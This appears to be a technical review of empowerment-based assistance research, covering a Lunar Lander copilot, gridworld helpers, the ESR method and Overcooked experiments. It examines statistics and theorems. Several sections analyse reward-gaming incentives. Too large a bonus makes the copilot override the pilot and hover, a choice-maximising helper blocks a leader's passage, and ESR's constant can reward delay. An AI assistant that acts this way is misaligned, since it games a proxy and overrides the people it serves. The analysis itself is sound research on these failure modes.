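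The experiment tests whether a bonus for control improves a copilot that is already trying to work out the goal, which is arguably a more practical question than which pure design wins. It doesn't include a copilot with only the bonus, which would have been a true empowerment assistant. It also leaves out the explicit goal inference that had worked best in 2018, so the results don't show whether the bonus still helps once the copilot has a good estimate of the landing site. Later work tends to overlook that this copilot combines the bonus with goal inference. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe the 2020 method as help that ignores goals and so does not directly bring the human closer to one. That description fits the block-moving task but not the Lunar Lander copilot.

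### Results with simulated pilots

Du and colleagues trained copilots with each of the four pilots, for 500 games each. They then paired every copilot with every pilot and counted successful landings in 100 games, averaged over 10 random seeds. The table gives each pilot's percentage of successful landings with its best copilot.

| | Noop | Laggy | Noisy | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 0 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 0 |
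| Copilot without the bonus | 5.9 | 38.4 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| Copilot with the bonus | 9.7 | 37.3 | 30.7 | 10.8 |

A program given the flags' location lands 58.2% of the time on its own, so even the best of these teams lands much less often than a copilot could with that information.

The bonus makes a large difference for the Noisy pilot, a moderate one for the Sensor pilot and none for the Laggy pilot. Chance could easily produce the 1.1-point gap for Laggy, even if all 1,000 games behind each figure were independent. The lack of effect for Laggy is a little surprising, because slow reactions should matter less in a slower, steadier craft, so stabilisation seems likely to help this pilot most. Perhaps the copilot learned to steady the craft for this pilot from the landing reward alone, so the bonus added little.

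The Noop result needs a different explanation, because this pilot's last 20 actions are always the same. They carry no information about the landing site, and the pilot would not use any extra control. It must succeed only when the copilot happens to land where the flags are. The rise from 5.9% to 9.7% must have come from the copilot landing safely more often, or landing at the flags more often by chance.

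Reporting the best copilot for each pilot raises all the figures in the lower two rows, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. It may raise the bottom row more. Du and colleagues tried coefficients for the bonus from 0.00001 to 10 and found 0.001 to be the best, while the copilot without the bonus had no such setting. If they moved in factors of ten, they tried seven values with four training pilots, or 28 copilots against 4. If all the copilots were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 28 would score about 3 points higher, on average, than the best of 4. That would explain most of the Noop result but only a small part of the 22 points for Noisy.

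Another weakness of the Noisy result is that the copilot without the bonus did worse than no copilot (8.5% against 11.6%). In 2018, a copilot without a bonus had raised the same kind of pilot's success rate from 15% to 24%. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because the 2018 copilot saw only the current action and trained for about 600 games with this pilot, and the undegraded program also succeeded more often in that study. Still, measured against 24%, the gain from the bonus would be about 7 points instead of 22. Du and colleagues may have compared their method with an unusually poor copilot in the case where the method looks best.

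The Sensor pilot's results also show that choices about training and about when to override can change the score by more than the bonus did. Its best score in 2020 was 10.8%, with the bonus. In 2018, Reddy and colleagues reported 6% for this pilot in one experiment and 46% in another, both times with a copilot that had trained with it and had no empowerment term. They also found that the Sensor pilot does best with $\alpha = 0$, when the copilot treats the pilot's thrusts purely as a signal and does all the flying.

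### Why too large a bonus makes the copilot hover

Raising the coefficient made the copilot concentrate more on stabilising the lander. Du and colleagues report that when the coefficient was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and simply hover.

A simple model of the lander shows why. Ignore tilt, and let the lander start at height $h_0$ with vertical speed $v_0$. After $T$ steps its height is

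$$h_T = h_0 + v_0 T + \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the effect of the engine at step $t$ and the weight $w_t$ is larger for earlier steps, whose effects have longer to build up. If the actions are random and independent, the variance of $h_T$ is $\sum_t w_t^2 \operatorname{Var}(a_t)$. Neither $h_0$ nor $v_0$ appears in it. High in the air, then, a falling lander earns the same bonus as a stationary one.

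This changes near the ground, where the simulated trajectories start to hit the surface within $T$ steps, so their end positions bunch together and the variance drops. The copilot can avoid this drop in variance by descending slowly, which is what a struggling pilot needs, or by not descending at all. The same incentive produces both behaviours, and the coefficient determines which one earns more reward. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper had seen the problem from the definition alone and asked whether the proxy gives the copilot a reason to prevent the landing.

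Suppose a landing is worth 100 and a crash −100, and that an attempt to land succeeds with probability 0.6. The attempt is worth $0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 100 = 20$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a copilot that hovers indefinitely and earns a bonus of $b$ per step collects $b/(1-0.99) = 100b$. Hovering is then the better choice as soon as $b$ exceeds 0.2. If the chance of success is only 0.5, the attempt is worth nothing and any bonus at all is enough. (A penalty for running out of time shifts these thresholds, but discounting makes it small when the end of the game is far away.)

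A copilot can hover more when it is unsure where to land, even without an empowerment term, and an empowerment bonus adds to that tendency. The 2018 copilot with the Noop pilot, which rarely crashed and almost never landed, is probably an example. McMahan and colleagues saw something similar when eight people flew with a copilot that had learned to imitate expert flying. In 13.8% of those games, time ran out before the lander touched down, which never happened when the same people flew alone.

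The way the program computes the variance may add to it as well. The published algorithm returns a single variance for the flattened list of final positions. If flattening puts the horizontal coordinates $x$ and the vertical coordinates $y$ into one list, the result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(y) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2.$$

The last term depends on the lander's position, not on control. Above the centre of the screen, where $\bar{x}$ is close to 0, it grows with the square of the height, so a copilot would get a larger bonus simply by staying high. Taking the variance of each coordinate separately and adding the two would remove the term.

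### Twenty people

Du and colleagues then tested the two copilots with 20 people aged 21 to 49. Each person practised for 25 games and then played 50 games with each copilot, without being told how they differed. The researchers balanced the order across participants so that improvement from practice would not favour either copilot. Both copilots had already trained for 500 games with the Laggy pilot, and they continued to train as each person played. The coefficient was 0.001, the best value from the simulations.

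Participants landed successfully in 17% of games without the bonus and in 33% with it, or about 8 and 16 landings out of 50. The standard deviations between participants were 9 and 7 percentage points. If each person's success rates with the two copilots were uncorrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 21 points. A paired test gave $p < 0.0001$.

This is better evidence than the simulations, because the experimenters fixed the coefficient before the participants played and did not pick the best of several copilots afterwards. If every participant had a 33% chance of landing each time, scores over 50 games would still have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, which is almost all of the variation seen with the bonus. Without the bonus, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 5.3 points, but the actual figure was 9. The copilot with the bonus seems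 to have helped everyone about equally, while the one without it seems to have helped some people much more than others.

The paper leaves open whether each participant received a freshly pretrained copilot or whether all 20 flew with copies of the same two. If there were only two, the test shows that one was better for people in general, but not quite that the bonus made it better, because two runs of the same training program can produce copilots of quite different quality. A reviewer of Du and colleagues asked for details of the pretraining and also doubted that a copilot could learn much from 50 games with a person after 500 with a program. A comparison with copilots frozen after pretraining would have answered that doubt. The study also had no condition in which people flew alone, so it does not show how much either copilot helped.

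Oddly, the copilots that people flew with had been trained with the Laggy pilot, whose best score in simulation was the same with or without the bonus. With people, the bonus made a twofold difference, so tests with the Laggy pilot alone would have suggested that it was useless. People react slowly too, but they also press wrong keys and change how they fly in response to the copilot, and these differences evidently matter here.

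After playing, participants rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The last column gives each p-value multiplied by about seven to correct for the number of statements.

| Statement | With bonus | Without bonus | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control of the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| It often overrode useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
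| It gave too little assistance | 3.0 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| It gave too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| It improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| It made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| It increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

Only the statement about making parts of the task easier remains significant after the correction. The biggest difference in the table is in the rating for sufficient control, which an empowerment bonus should raise, but with 20 people and seven statements it falls short of significance. The survey therefore leaves open whether people felt more in control. In a direct comparison of the copilots, participants leaned towards the one with the bonus. The mean was 4.9 out of 7, and the most common answer was 7.

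### Stabilisation without a rule for it

The copilot with the bonus helped mainly by making the lander slower and steadier. On their project page, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues report that the copilot without the bonus let the lander build up too much momentum and sometimes took over and crashed it. Nobody had programmed the copilot with the bonus to slow the lander down. Du and colleagues see this as a main attraction of the method, since earlier shared-control systems relied on hand-written rules to keep a machine steady.

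For Lunar Lander, though, a hand-written rule is easy to find. The 2018 copilot was penalised for speed and tilt, and it too produced smooth, gradual descents. Reddy and colleagues tested it with 12 people, all of whom landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with it than alone. Some said it stabilised the craft too aggressively, a complaint that would fit a copilot with too large an empowerment bonus. Du and colleagues describe their landing reward only briefly, and it is unclear whether they kept this penalty. If they dropped it, restoring it might have closed part of the gap between 17% and 33%. If they kept it, the bonus improved on a rule designed for the same purpose, which would be more impressive.

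The bonus should be more useful for machines whose dangers the designer cannot list in advance. Even then, the designer has to choose the coefficient, the horizon and the quantities whose variance counts, and the copilot needs a simulator that can run trajectories from any state. The variance estimate from ten trajectories is also rough. If end positions are normally distributed, its standard error is 47% of the true variance, though these errors partly average out over many training steps.

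### Whose control the bonus measures

In the block-moving task, the assistant's reward depended on where the human could go. In Lunar Lander, the simulated trajectories consist of random actions by the lander, which the copilot has no chance to accept or override. The bonus therefore measures how controllable the spacecraft is, regardless of who controls it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot's and the copilot's empowerment are coupled because they fly the same spacecraft.

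If the copilot overrides every command, the pilot's actions carry no information about where the lander ends up, so the pilot's empowerment in the original sense is zero. The variance bonus can still be at its highest then, with the lander hovering high above the ground. Hovering therefore reflects a flaw in the variance bonus at least as much as in the idea of empowerment. A bonus based on the pilot's commands as the copilot carries them out would penalise a copilot that ignored them.

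Participants said that, even with a well-chosen coefficient, the copilot with the bonus gave them more stability but took away some of their control over the side thrusters. Most could work with this because the slower craft left them time to steer to the flags, which gave them more control over where it landed. They tended to prefer this copilot, but their average rating for whether it often overrode useful commands was 4.5, slightly on the side of agreement.

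People's sense of control is an unreliable guide to how much control they have. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked people to steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. When the computer ignored their mistaken key presses, people performed better and felt more in control, although fewer of their key presses affected the dot. Success can also increase the sense of control after the fact. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, made the target change colour unpredictably, and its colour when the dot arrived decided whether the trial counted as a success. People reported more control over the dot in successful trials, even though steering it had been almost the same in unsuccessful ones. A copilot that doubles the number of landings would probably get higher ratings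 for control for that reason alone, so the difference between the ratings of 4.7 and 3.6 is weak evidence of how far the pilots' commands determined the flight.

Help can also lower the sense of control while it improves the result. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people guided a robot arm to an object while a computer supplied between none and all of the direction of movement. As the computer's share rose, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less in control. This may differ from the moving dot result because the computer filtered out mistakes in that experiment, but pushed the arm in directions the person had not asked for in this one. A Lunar Lander copilot does some of each when it adds braking to one command and replaces the steering in another.

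Better measurements are available. McMahan and colleagues asked their Lunar Lander players how much they felt in control and, separately, how much their inputs affected the lander's path, because a person flying alone may have full authority over the craft and still feel helpless. Collier and colleagues also computed the angle between the movement a person commanded and the one the arm made, and found that larger angles went with a weaker sense of control. The equivalent in Lunar Lander is the share of steps on which the copilot took a different action from the one the pilot requested, which the game can record without a survey. Du and colleagues do not report this share for either copilot.

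## Harder gridworlds: doors, dead ends and up to ten blocks

Du and colleagues chose the tasks in which AvE did well, but two other groups later tested it in their own gridworlds, where it often failed. Each group proposed a replacement. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), by Franzmeyer and colleagues, rewards a helper for the amount of choice another agent has. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reuses the block-moving task with up to ten blocks and trains an assistant on a learned estimate of effective empowerment.

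### Three estimates of choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues call the agent being helped the leader. The helper doesn't know the leader's goal. Its reward is one of three estimates of the leader's choice:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader could be in after $n$ steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, $H(S_n \mid s)$, so a state the leader will almost certainly never enter adds almost nothing.
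- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, $H(A \mid s)$. It is the cheapest to compute because it needs no simulation of the future, but it assumes that different actions lead to different states.

The estimates differ on the 5×5 board used earlier. The table gives their values one step ahead for three leaders, each of which always tries to move in one of the four directions.

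| Leader | Discrete choice | Entropic choice | Immediate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the centre, going east with probability 0.7 and each other way with 0.1 | 4 states | 1.36 bits | 1.36 bits |
| In the centre, going each way with probability 0.25 | 4 states | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Shut in a corner, trying each way with probability 0.25 | 1 state | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The immediate choice estimate is wrong for the trapped leader, because it gives the highest possible score for pushing at random against walls and blocks. The other two estimates reflect that this leader can't go anywhere.

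Both entropies are also higher for an aimless leader than for a purposeful one. The first leader in the table behaves like the noisily rational human from the start of the report, with a goal to the east. If the helper could remove that goal, the leader would have no reason to prefer any direction and would behave like the second leader. Both entropies would then rise from 1.36 to 2 bits. Discrete choice would stay at 4, but it gives a state the leader might enter once in a million tries the same weight as one the leader enters every time.

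The original definition of empowerment subtracts randomness that the leader doesn't control, but none of the three measures does. In a deterministic world with a fixed assistant policy, the omission makes no difference, and one-step entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's action and the next state. It is then very close to the effective empowerment that Myers and colleagues later used.

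### A door and a dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran AvE in two small tasks with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. In one task, the helper has to open a door for the leader. In the other, the leader uses a dead-end passage and the helper only has to keep out of the way. AvE opened the door only at horizon 3 and left the passage clear only at horizon 1, so none of the three worked in both tasks.

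A finer sweep in the paper's appendix changes that conclusion somewhat. It covers every horizon from 1 to 12:

| AvE's horizon | Opens the door | Leaves the passage clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 to 5 | yes | no |
| 6 to 12 | no | no |

AvE can solve both tasks with a horizon of 2, but a designer would have to find this setting by testing it on tasks where success is already measurable. A designer who doesn't know what the person will want can't run that test, and a different layout would probably need a different horizon.

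A very short horizon fails at the door because, if the nearest cell beyond it is two steps away, opening the door adds nothing to the number of cells the leader can reach in one step. The failure at long horizons is harder to explain. The simulated futures may include the helper's own moves, as they seem to in the block-moving task, where Du and colleagues counted the end positions of the blocks and the human together. Over a long simulated future the helper may open the door anyway, so it matters little whether the door is closed now. Sampling may also contribute, because random trajectories seldom go far in one direction and so seldom pass through a narrow opening.

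The dead end poses the same problem as the goal inside a tunnel, and the horizon affects the strength of the helper's incentive to block the way. Suppose the leader stands at the edge of a large room, facing a long passage one cell wide, and the helper's reward at each step is the leader's discrete choice. With a horizon of 2, the leader can reach 11 cells if the passage is open, 7 after one step inside, and 5 from the second step onwards. If the helper stands in the mouth of the passage, it gets a reward of 9 per step while the leader waits.

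Which total is higher depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much the helper values later rewards. Blocking wins when

$$\frac{9}{1-\gamma} > 11 + 7\gamma + \frac{5\gamma^2}{1-\gamma},$$

which is true for any $\gamma$ above about 0.41. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.50 for a horizon of 1, 0.38 for a horizon of 3 and 0.34 for a horizon of 12. Taking the logarithm of the count, as AvE does, lowers all four thresholds a little and keeps their order.

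A longer horizon thus makes blocking attractive to helpers that discount the future more heavily. With $\gamma = 0.4$, a helper would leave this passage open at horizons of 1 and 2 and block it at 3 and above. AvE showed the same pattern in a different layout with different settings, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the mechanism is general.

Franzmeyer and colleagues report that their replacement helper can also block the leader's path. In the simple model above, it does so whenever it gives the future enough weight, and even with a horizon of 1 it blocks the leader once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. Most applications of reinforcement learning use discount factors well above that. Lowering $\gamma$ would stop the blocking, but a helper that ignores the future won't walk across a room to open a door, since the leader's choice increases only when the helper gets there.

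### Foraging and tag

The paper's other experiments are larger and measure how much worse the helper does when it doesn't know the leader's reward. In a foraging task, some food takes more than one agent to collect. In a game of tag, helpers can protect the leader from pursuers. The comparison helpers learned from the true reward, so they were trained explicitly to cooperate.

Franzmeyer and colleagues found that helpers trained only on the leader's choice did about as well as these, and in some cases better. By contrast, the human in the block-moving task always took longer to reach the goal with AvE than with its oracle.

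No helper can earn more of the true reward than the best possible policy for it, so where the choice-maximising helpers came out ahead, the helpers trained on the true reward must have fallen short of that policy. A likely reason is that choice gives feedback at every step. In tag, a helper rewarded for the leader's safety may learn little until someone catches the leader, while the reward of a helper trained on choice falls as soon as the pursuers close in. The result therefore shows that choice is a good training signal in these games, but it is little evidence about games where the true reward is also easy to learn from.

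Both games also suit the method. A leader in tag mostly needs room to move, which is what the helper's reward measures. The other agents in tag are opponents, so the helper does no harm by getting in their way. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work on goal-agnostic assistance either pairs one assistant with one simulated user or treats everyone else as an adversary.

### How ESR learns what the human's actions change

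Myers and colleagues wanted a method that didn't require simulating futures, because the number of possible futures grows very quickly with the size of the environment. They called it Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). A successor representation, an older idea in reinforcement learning, describes a state by the states that tend to follow it.

ESR learns from records of what happened: the state, the assistant's action $a^R$, the human's action $a^H$, and a state $s^+$ that occurred some random number of steps later. Neural networks turn these into three lists of numbers, or representations:

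- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ describes the present situation including the human's action.
- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ describes the same situation without the human's action.
- $\psi(s^+)$ describes a later state.

Training makes the inner product of a present and a future representation large when that future really tends to follow. It does this with a contrastive loss, which sets the networks a matching problem. Take a batch of $N$ situations, with representations $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and the $N$ later states that followed them, with representations $y_1, \dots, y_N$. For each situation, the networks must pick out the true later state from all $N$, and the probability they give it is

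$$\frac{e^{x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_i \cdot y_j}}.$$

If there are three candidates, and the inner product is 2 for the right one and 0 for the others, the right one has a probability of 0.79. Training raises the logarithm of this probability. It also does this in reverse, matching each later state to its situation. Training does both kinds of matching twice, once with $\phi$ and once with $\phi'$.

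A state that is common everywhere is no clue to what came before it. The networks therefore do best if the inner product measures how much more likely a later state is after this situation than it is in general. After enough training,

$$\phi(s, a^R, a^H) \cdot \psi(s^+) = \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+)} - \log C_1,$$

where $C_1$ is a constant. The inner product with $\phi'$ has the same form without $a^H$ and with another constant, $C_2$. Subtracting one from the other cancels $P(s^+)$, and the assistant's reward is the difference:

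$$r = \big(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\big) \cdot \psi(s^+) = \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)} + \text{constant}.$$

The reward is high when knowing the human's action makes the outcome much easier to predict. Suppose the human chooses east or west with equal probability and ends up on the chosen side nine times in ten. If they choose east and arrive there, the reward is $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits. If they choose east and land in the west, it is $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits. The average is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between the choice and the outcome. If the human is trapped, knowing their action doesn't change the prediction, so the reward is zero.

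The last part is ordinary reinforcement learning. The assistant acts alongside the human for a while, the networks update the three representations, the assistant adjusts its policy to increase the resulting reward, and the cycle repeats. The assistant adds up rewards over time, so it can learn to make moves that are rewarded only several steps later.

According to Myers and colleagues, the unknown constant does not affect which policy is best. That is true if every episode lasts equally long. But if an episode ends when the human reaches the goal, a positive constant rewards the assistant for every extra step and a negative one penalises it. Even without the constant, the assistant has some incentive to delay, because mutual information is never negative and the total can only grow while the episode continues. The Lunar Lander copilot had a similar incentive to hover.

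ESR must observe the human's actions and learn by trial and error with the human present, but it doesn't need a list of goals or a model of how people behave. Each run took 5 to 10 hours of computing with a simulated human. Myers and colleagues list the lack of tests with real people as a limitation.

A good model of the human's next action allows a simpler estimate of empowerment. The entropy of that action, called immediate choice, is an upper limit on the information the action can carry about the future. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this limit to train assistants that write text with a person. The assistant fills in text that a language model can easily predict, because the person would gain little influence by writing it themselves.

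### Two, five, seven and ten blocks

Myers and colleagues trained assistants on the block-moving task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks, using 20 random seeds. On a 5×5 board, ten blocks and the human leave only 14 free cells. They compared ESR with an assistant that acted at random, with AvE, and with the goal-inference assistant from the original experiment, which had access to a model of the world. They also tested a reward-inference assistant, which learns from the human's behaviour how valuable each action seems to be and infers a reward from those values.

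With two blocks, ESR and AvE ended up with similar rewards, but AvE reached that level sooner. With more blocks, ESR earned significantly more than AvE, which did worse than the random assistant. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on everything except the two-block task. The paper presents these results as learning curves without a table of final scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

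More blocks probably hurt the inference methods because they trap the human more often. A trapped human can't walk towards anything, so an assistant that infers goals from movement has nothing to learn from. ESR can still learn, because it depends only on whether the human's actions have an effect.

AvE's drop below random is more surprising. In the original experiment, both AvE and its variance proxy succeeded in every trial with four blocks around the human, and one more block doesn't obviously explain the drop. Differences in the layouts and scoring may account for part of it.

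AvE's horizon could also contribute to its failure with five or more blocks. Franzmeyer and colleagues had already shown that AvE can succeed at a horizon of 2 and fail at 1 or 6. Myers and colleagues leave such settings to their published code and do not report a sweep over AvE's horizon, so the failure could be due to the method itself or to the horizon they used.

AvE will probably also get worse as blocks are added, whatever its horizon, because the original count includes the blocks' positions. Two blocks can occupy a 25-cell board in 300 ways, and ten blocks in about 3.3 million. With ten, nearly every one of 1,000 sampled trajectories may end in a new arrangement after only a few steps, so the count is close to 1,000 whether or not the human can move. A variance that includes the blocks has a similar problem, since ten blocks contribute 20 coordinates and the human only 2. An assistant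 rewarded on either measure would mainly keep the blocks free to move. If the baseline worked like this, a version of AvE that counted only the human's positions would have been a fairer comparison.

Two further experiments removed parts of ESR. One left the assistant's own action out of the representations, which made learning worse, especially with many blocks. Myers and colleagues think that including the action makes true futures easier to recognise, because the networks don't have to average over everything the assistant might have done. Including it also lets the reward differ directly between the assistant's moves, rather than only through the later state that happens to follow.

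In the other, the assistant greedily took whichever action had the highest immediate reward ($\gamma = 0$ instead of the usual 0.9), and it did far worse. On a crowded board, the block next to the human may be stuck behind another block, and moving the outer one first does nothing for the human at that step. The reward already depends on a later state, so even the greedy assistant looked ahead a little, but apparently it also needed to plan for situations in which the human would have more influence.

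### What the theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues base their theoretical case for effective empowerment on the theorem introduced earlier, $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \leq (\beta/e)\,\mathcal{J}$, where $\mathcal{J}$ is the human's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem assumes uniformly distributed rewards, reachable states and a $\gamma$ sufficiently close to 1.

Uniformly distributed rewards are different from a uniformly random goal cell. The theorem assumes that a fixed total of reward is divided among all the states, with every division equally likely. If the states were the 25 cells of the board, the most valuable cell would hold about 15% of the total on average, and the chance that any cell held more than half would be about 1.5 in a million. A person with such rewards mildly prefers some places to others, but in the block-moving task one cell holds all the reward, so the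 human wants only one thing. Myers and colleagues say that the argument extends to other distributions with a correction term for states that people are more likely to want, but computing that term requires some knowledge of what people want.

The condition on $\gamma$ causes more trouble. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the later state $s^+$ lies further ahead, and a single action has less effect on it. For example, suppose a human chooses at random, at every step, which of two rooms to be in next. They have complete control over where they are, but each choice affects $s^+$ only if $s^+$ is the very next state, which has probability $1-\gamma$. Their effective empowerment, added up over all time steps, is 0.072 bits for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.0072 bits for $\gamma = 0.99$, and it keeps falling towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

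Myers and colleagues argue in their proof that, for a given human and assistant, the distant future settles into a fixed pattern whatever the human does now. An action can then give information about the distant future only by revealing what kind of human is acting. If half of all people always go to the first room and half to the second, someone's first choice shows where they will be a thousand steps later, and carries 1 bit of information however large $\gamma$ is. The actions of one person with a known, unchanging reward reveal nothing of this kind, so in the limit their effective empowerment is zero, and the theorem guarantees only that their reward is at least zero.

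In the limit, then, only information about people's preferences remains. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a closely related quantity, goal revelation, which measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from the states that follow. They prove that it can be as high as possible even when nobody reaches their goal. For example, if the assistant swaps the two rooms, so that everyone who heads for one ends up in the other, everyone is in the wrong place but an observer can still tell exactly what each person wanted.

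The theorem rules this case out by assuming that the human knows how the assistant behaves and chooses accordingly. Such a human would notice the swap and head for the other room. Under that assumption, it is reasonable to conclude that people's choices reveal their preferences only when those choices affect what they get. The theorem is less reassuring about a person who has just met the assistant and does not yet know how it behaves.

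The scale of the rewards weakens the guarantee further. The theorem multiplies the reward for each step by $1-\gamma$ to keep the total between 0 and 1 over a long future. One step in the preferred room therefore adds very little reward, and a noisily rational human with a fixed $\beta$ hardly cares which room to enter. With $\beta = 10$, someone who wants only the first room chooses it with probability 0.71 when $\gamma = 0.9$, but 0.52 when $\gamma = 0.99$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the theorem describes people who choose almost at random.

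A much larger $\beta$ makes the person decisive again, but it also weakens the bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$, the person nearly always goes to the right room and their average reward is close to 1, but for one bit of effective empowerment (0.69 nats, the theorem's unit) the bound guarantees an average reward of only about 0.002.

The theorem also gives no bound on how close to 1 the discount factor must be, so it is unclear whether it covers the value of 0.9 that the assistant used in the gridworld. At that value the human's actions still measurably affect later states, which is probably why ESR learned to move the right blocks. The case for ESR therefore depends on its experiments. In the gridworld, ESR beat one version of AvE and two inference methods when assisting a simulated human.

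## The cooking game Overcooked

In the block-moving task, the human needs no more help once the way to the goal is clear. The cooking game Overcooked tests a different kind of help, because the assistant is a second cook who can do part of the work. Most researchers use a simplified version that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*.

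Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivered soup earns the team 20 points, and a standard game lasts 400 steps, or about a minute. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put or interact with whatever is in front of them.

The kitchens are deliberately narrow. In the Cramped Room layout, the cooks share one tight space and easily collide. Coordination Ring is a loop around a central counter, so cooks who walk in opposite directions block each other. Asymmetric Advantages, as *BCR-DRL* (2024) describes it, puts the cooks in separate areas with different access to the ingredients and equipment, so the difficulty there is dividing the work well.

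Empowerment suits this game less well than it suits the block-moving task. An assistant that made soup by itself would earn points, but it would not increase the human's effective empowerment, because the human's actions would have no influence on those soups. An empowerment assistant has a reason to do only the work that gives the human's actions more influence.

The goal is also the same in every game. The assistant isn't told that soup earns points, but it doesn't have to choose between several possible goals. Predicting what the other cook is about to do is harder than working out the goal.

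### ESR with a cloned human

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues tested ESR, their learned estimate of effective empowerment, with a simulated human from *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022). Laidlaw and Dragan made this human by behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. They used Carroll and colleagues' recordings of pairs of people playing together.

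The table gives the average reward for ESR, for the reward-inference assistant from the gridworld test, for AvE and for an assistant that acts at random.

| Layout | Training runs | Random | AvE | Reward inference | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 15 | 69.26 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 91.33 ± 4.08 |
| Coordination Ring | 5 | 6.02 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 8.40 ± 0.69 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | not stated | 59.36 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 72.00 ± 5.37 |

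ESR has the highest score in all three kitchens. It beats the random assistant by 32% in Cramped Room, 40% in Coordination Ring and 21% in Asymmetric Advantages. If the reported errors are standard errors, as they are in the same paper's gridworld charts, these leads are 5.4, 3.4 and 2.4 standard errors, respectively.

ESR's lead in Asymmetric Advantages is the least certain. If ESR were no better than random, a gap that large would turn up about 3% of the time with 15 training runs and about 8% of the time with 5, and Myers and colleagues do not say how many they used. Their text discusses only the other two layouts. The source of the simulated human for this layout is also unclear, because Laidlaw and Dragan give cloning settings for Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and a third layout, but not for Asymmetric Advantages.

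### Baselines that do worse than random

The two other methods do surprisingly badly. In the Cramped Room kitchen, reward inference scores 43% below the random assistant and AvE scores 93% below it, though Myers and colleagues describe AvE as no better than random.

One likely cause is that these assistants got in the way. Carroll and colleagues' cloned humans sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the other cook, so they added a rule that made the clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. Laidlaw and Dragan left that rule out. If Myers and colleagues used the clone unchanged, an assistant that stopped in the wrong place could have blocked it for the rest of the game, while a random assistant would soon have moved away.

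The scores partly fit this explanation. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks can't block each other's path, reward inference does as well as the random assistant. But AvE still does much worse there, so it must have had another problem. It may have left all the cooking to the human, while the random assistant occasionally dropped an onion into a pot. Testing an idle assistant, or the human alone in the kitchen, would help settle this. The table includes neither test, so it is also unclear how much of ESR's lead comes from useful work and how much from staying out of the way.

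These weak baselines limit what the experiment can show about inference. The comparison with the random assistant is still good evidence that ESR helps this simulated human in at least two of the kitchens. The comparison with reward inference shows only that ESR beat one implementation that wasn't working. An assistant that knew soup earned points could always match the random assistant by acting at random itself, so a score of 39 against 69 means that something went wrong in training.

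The assistant may have done poorly because it inferred the wrong reward, or because it inferred the right one but failed to learn how to earn it. Training the same assistant on the true reward would distinguish the two. If this oracle also scored about 39, faulty inference would not explain the result.

The second kind of failure is common in this game. Carroll and colleagues found that assistants trained from the start with a competent human model often never learned to cook, because the model was already earning points without them. They solved this by training each assistant with a copy of itself first, then switching gradually to the human model. An assistant that had inferred the right reward could still fail this way. ESR is probably less exposed to the problem, because its reward depends on the effect of each human action and can come before a soup is finished.

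Carroll and colleagues had already built much stronger assistants to compare ESR with. They trained one on the soup reward with a cloned human, then tested it with a second clone made from different recordings. It did much better than assistants that had trained only with copies of themselves. They also trained a "gold standard" assistant with the same clone used to test it. In a study with 60 real people, the assistant trained with a cloned human again scored significantly higher overall than the assistants trained without one. Comparing ESR with either of the assistants trained with clones would have shown how much of the possible improvement ESR achieved.

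### How much soup the scores represent

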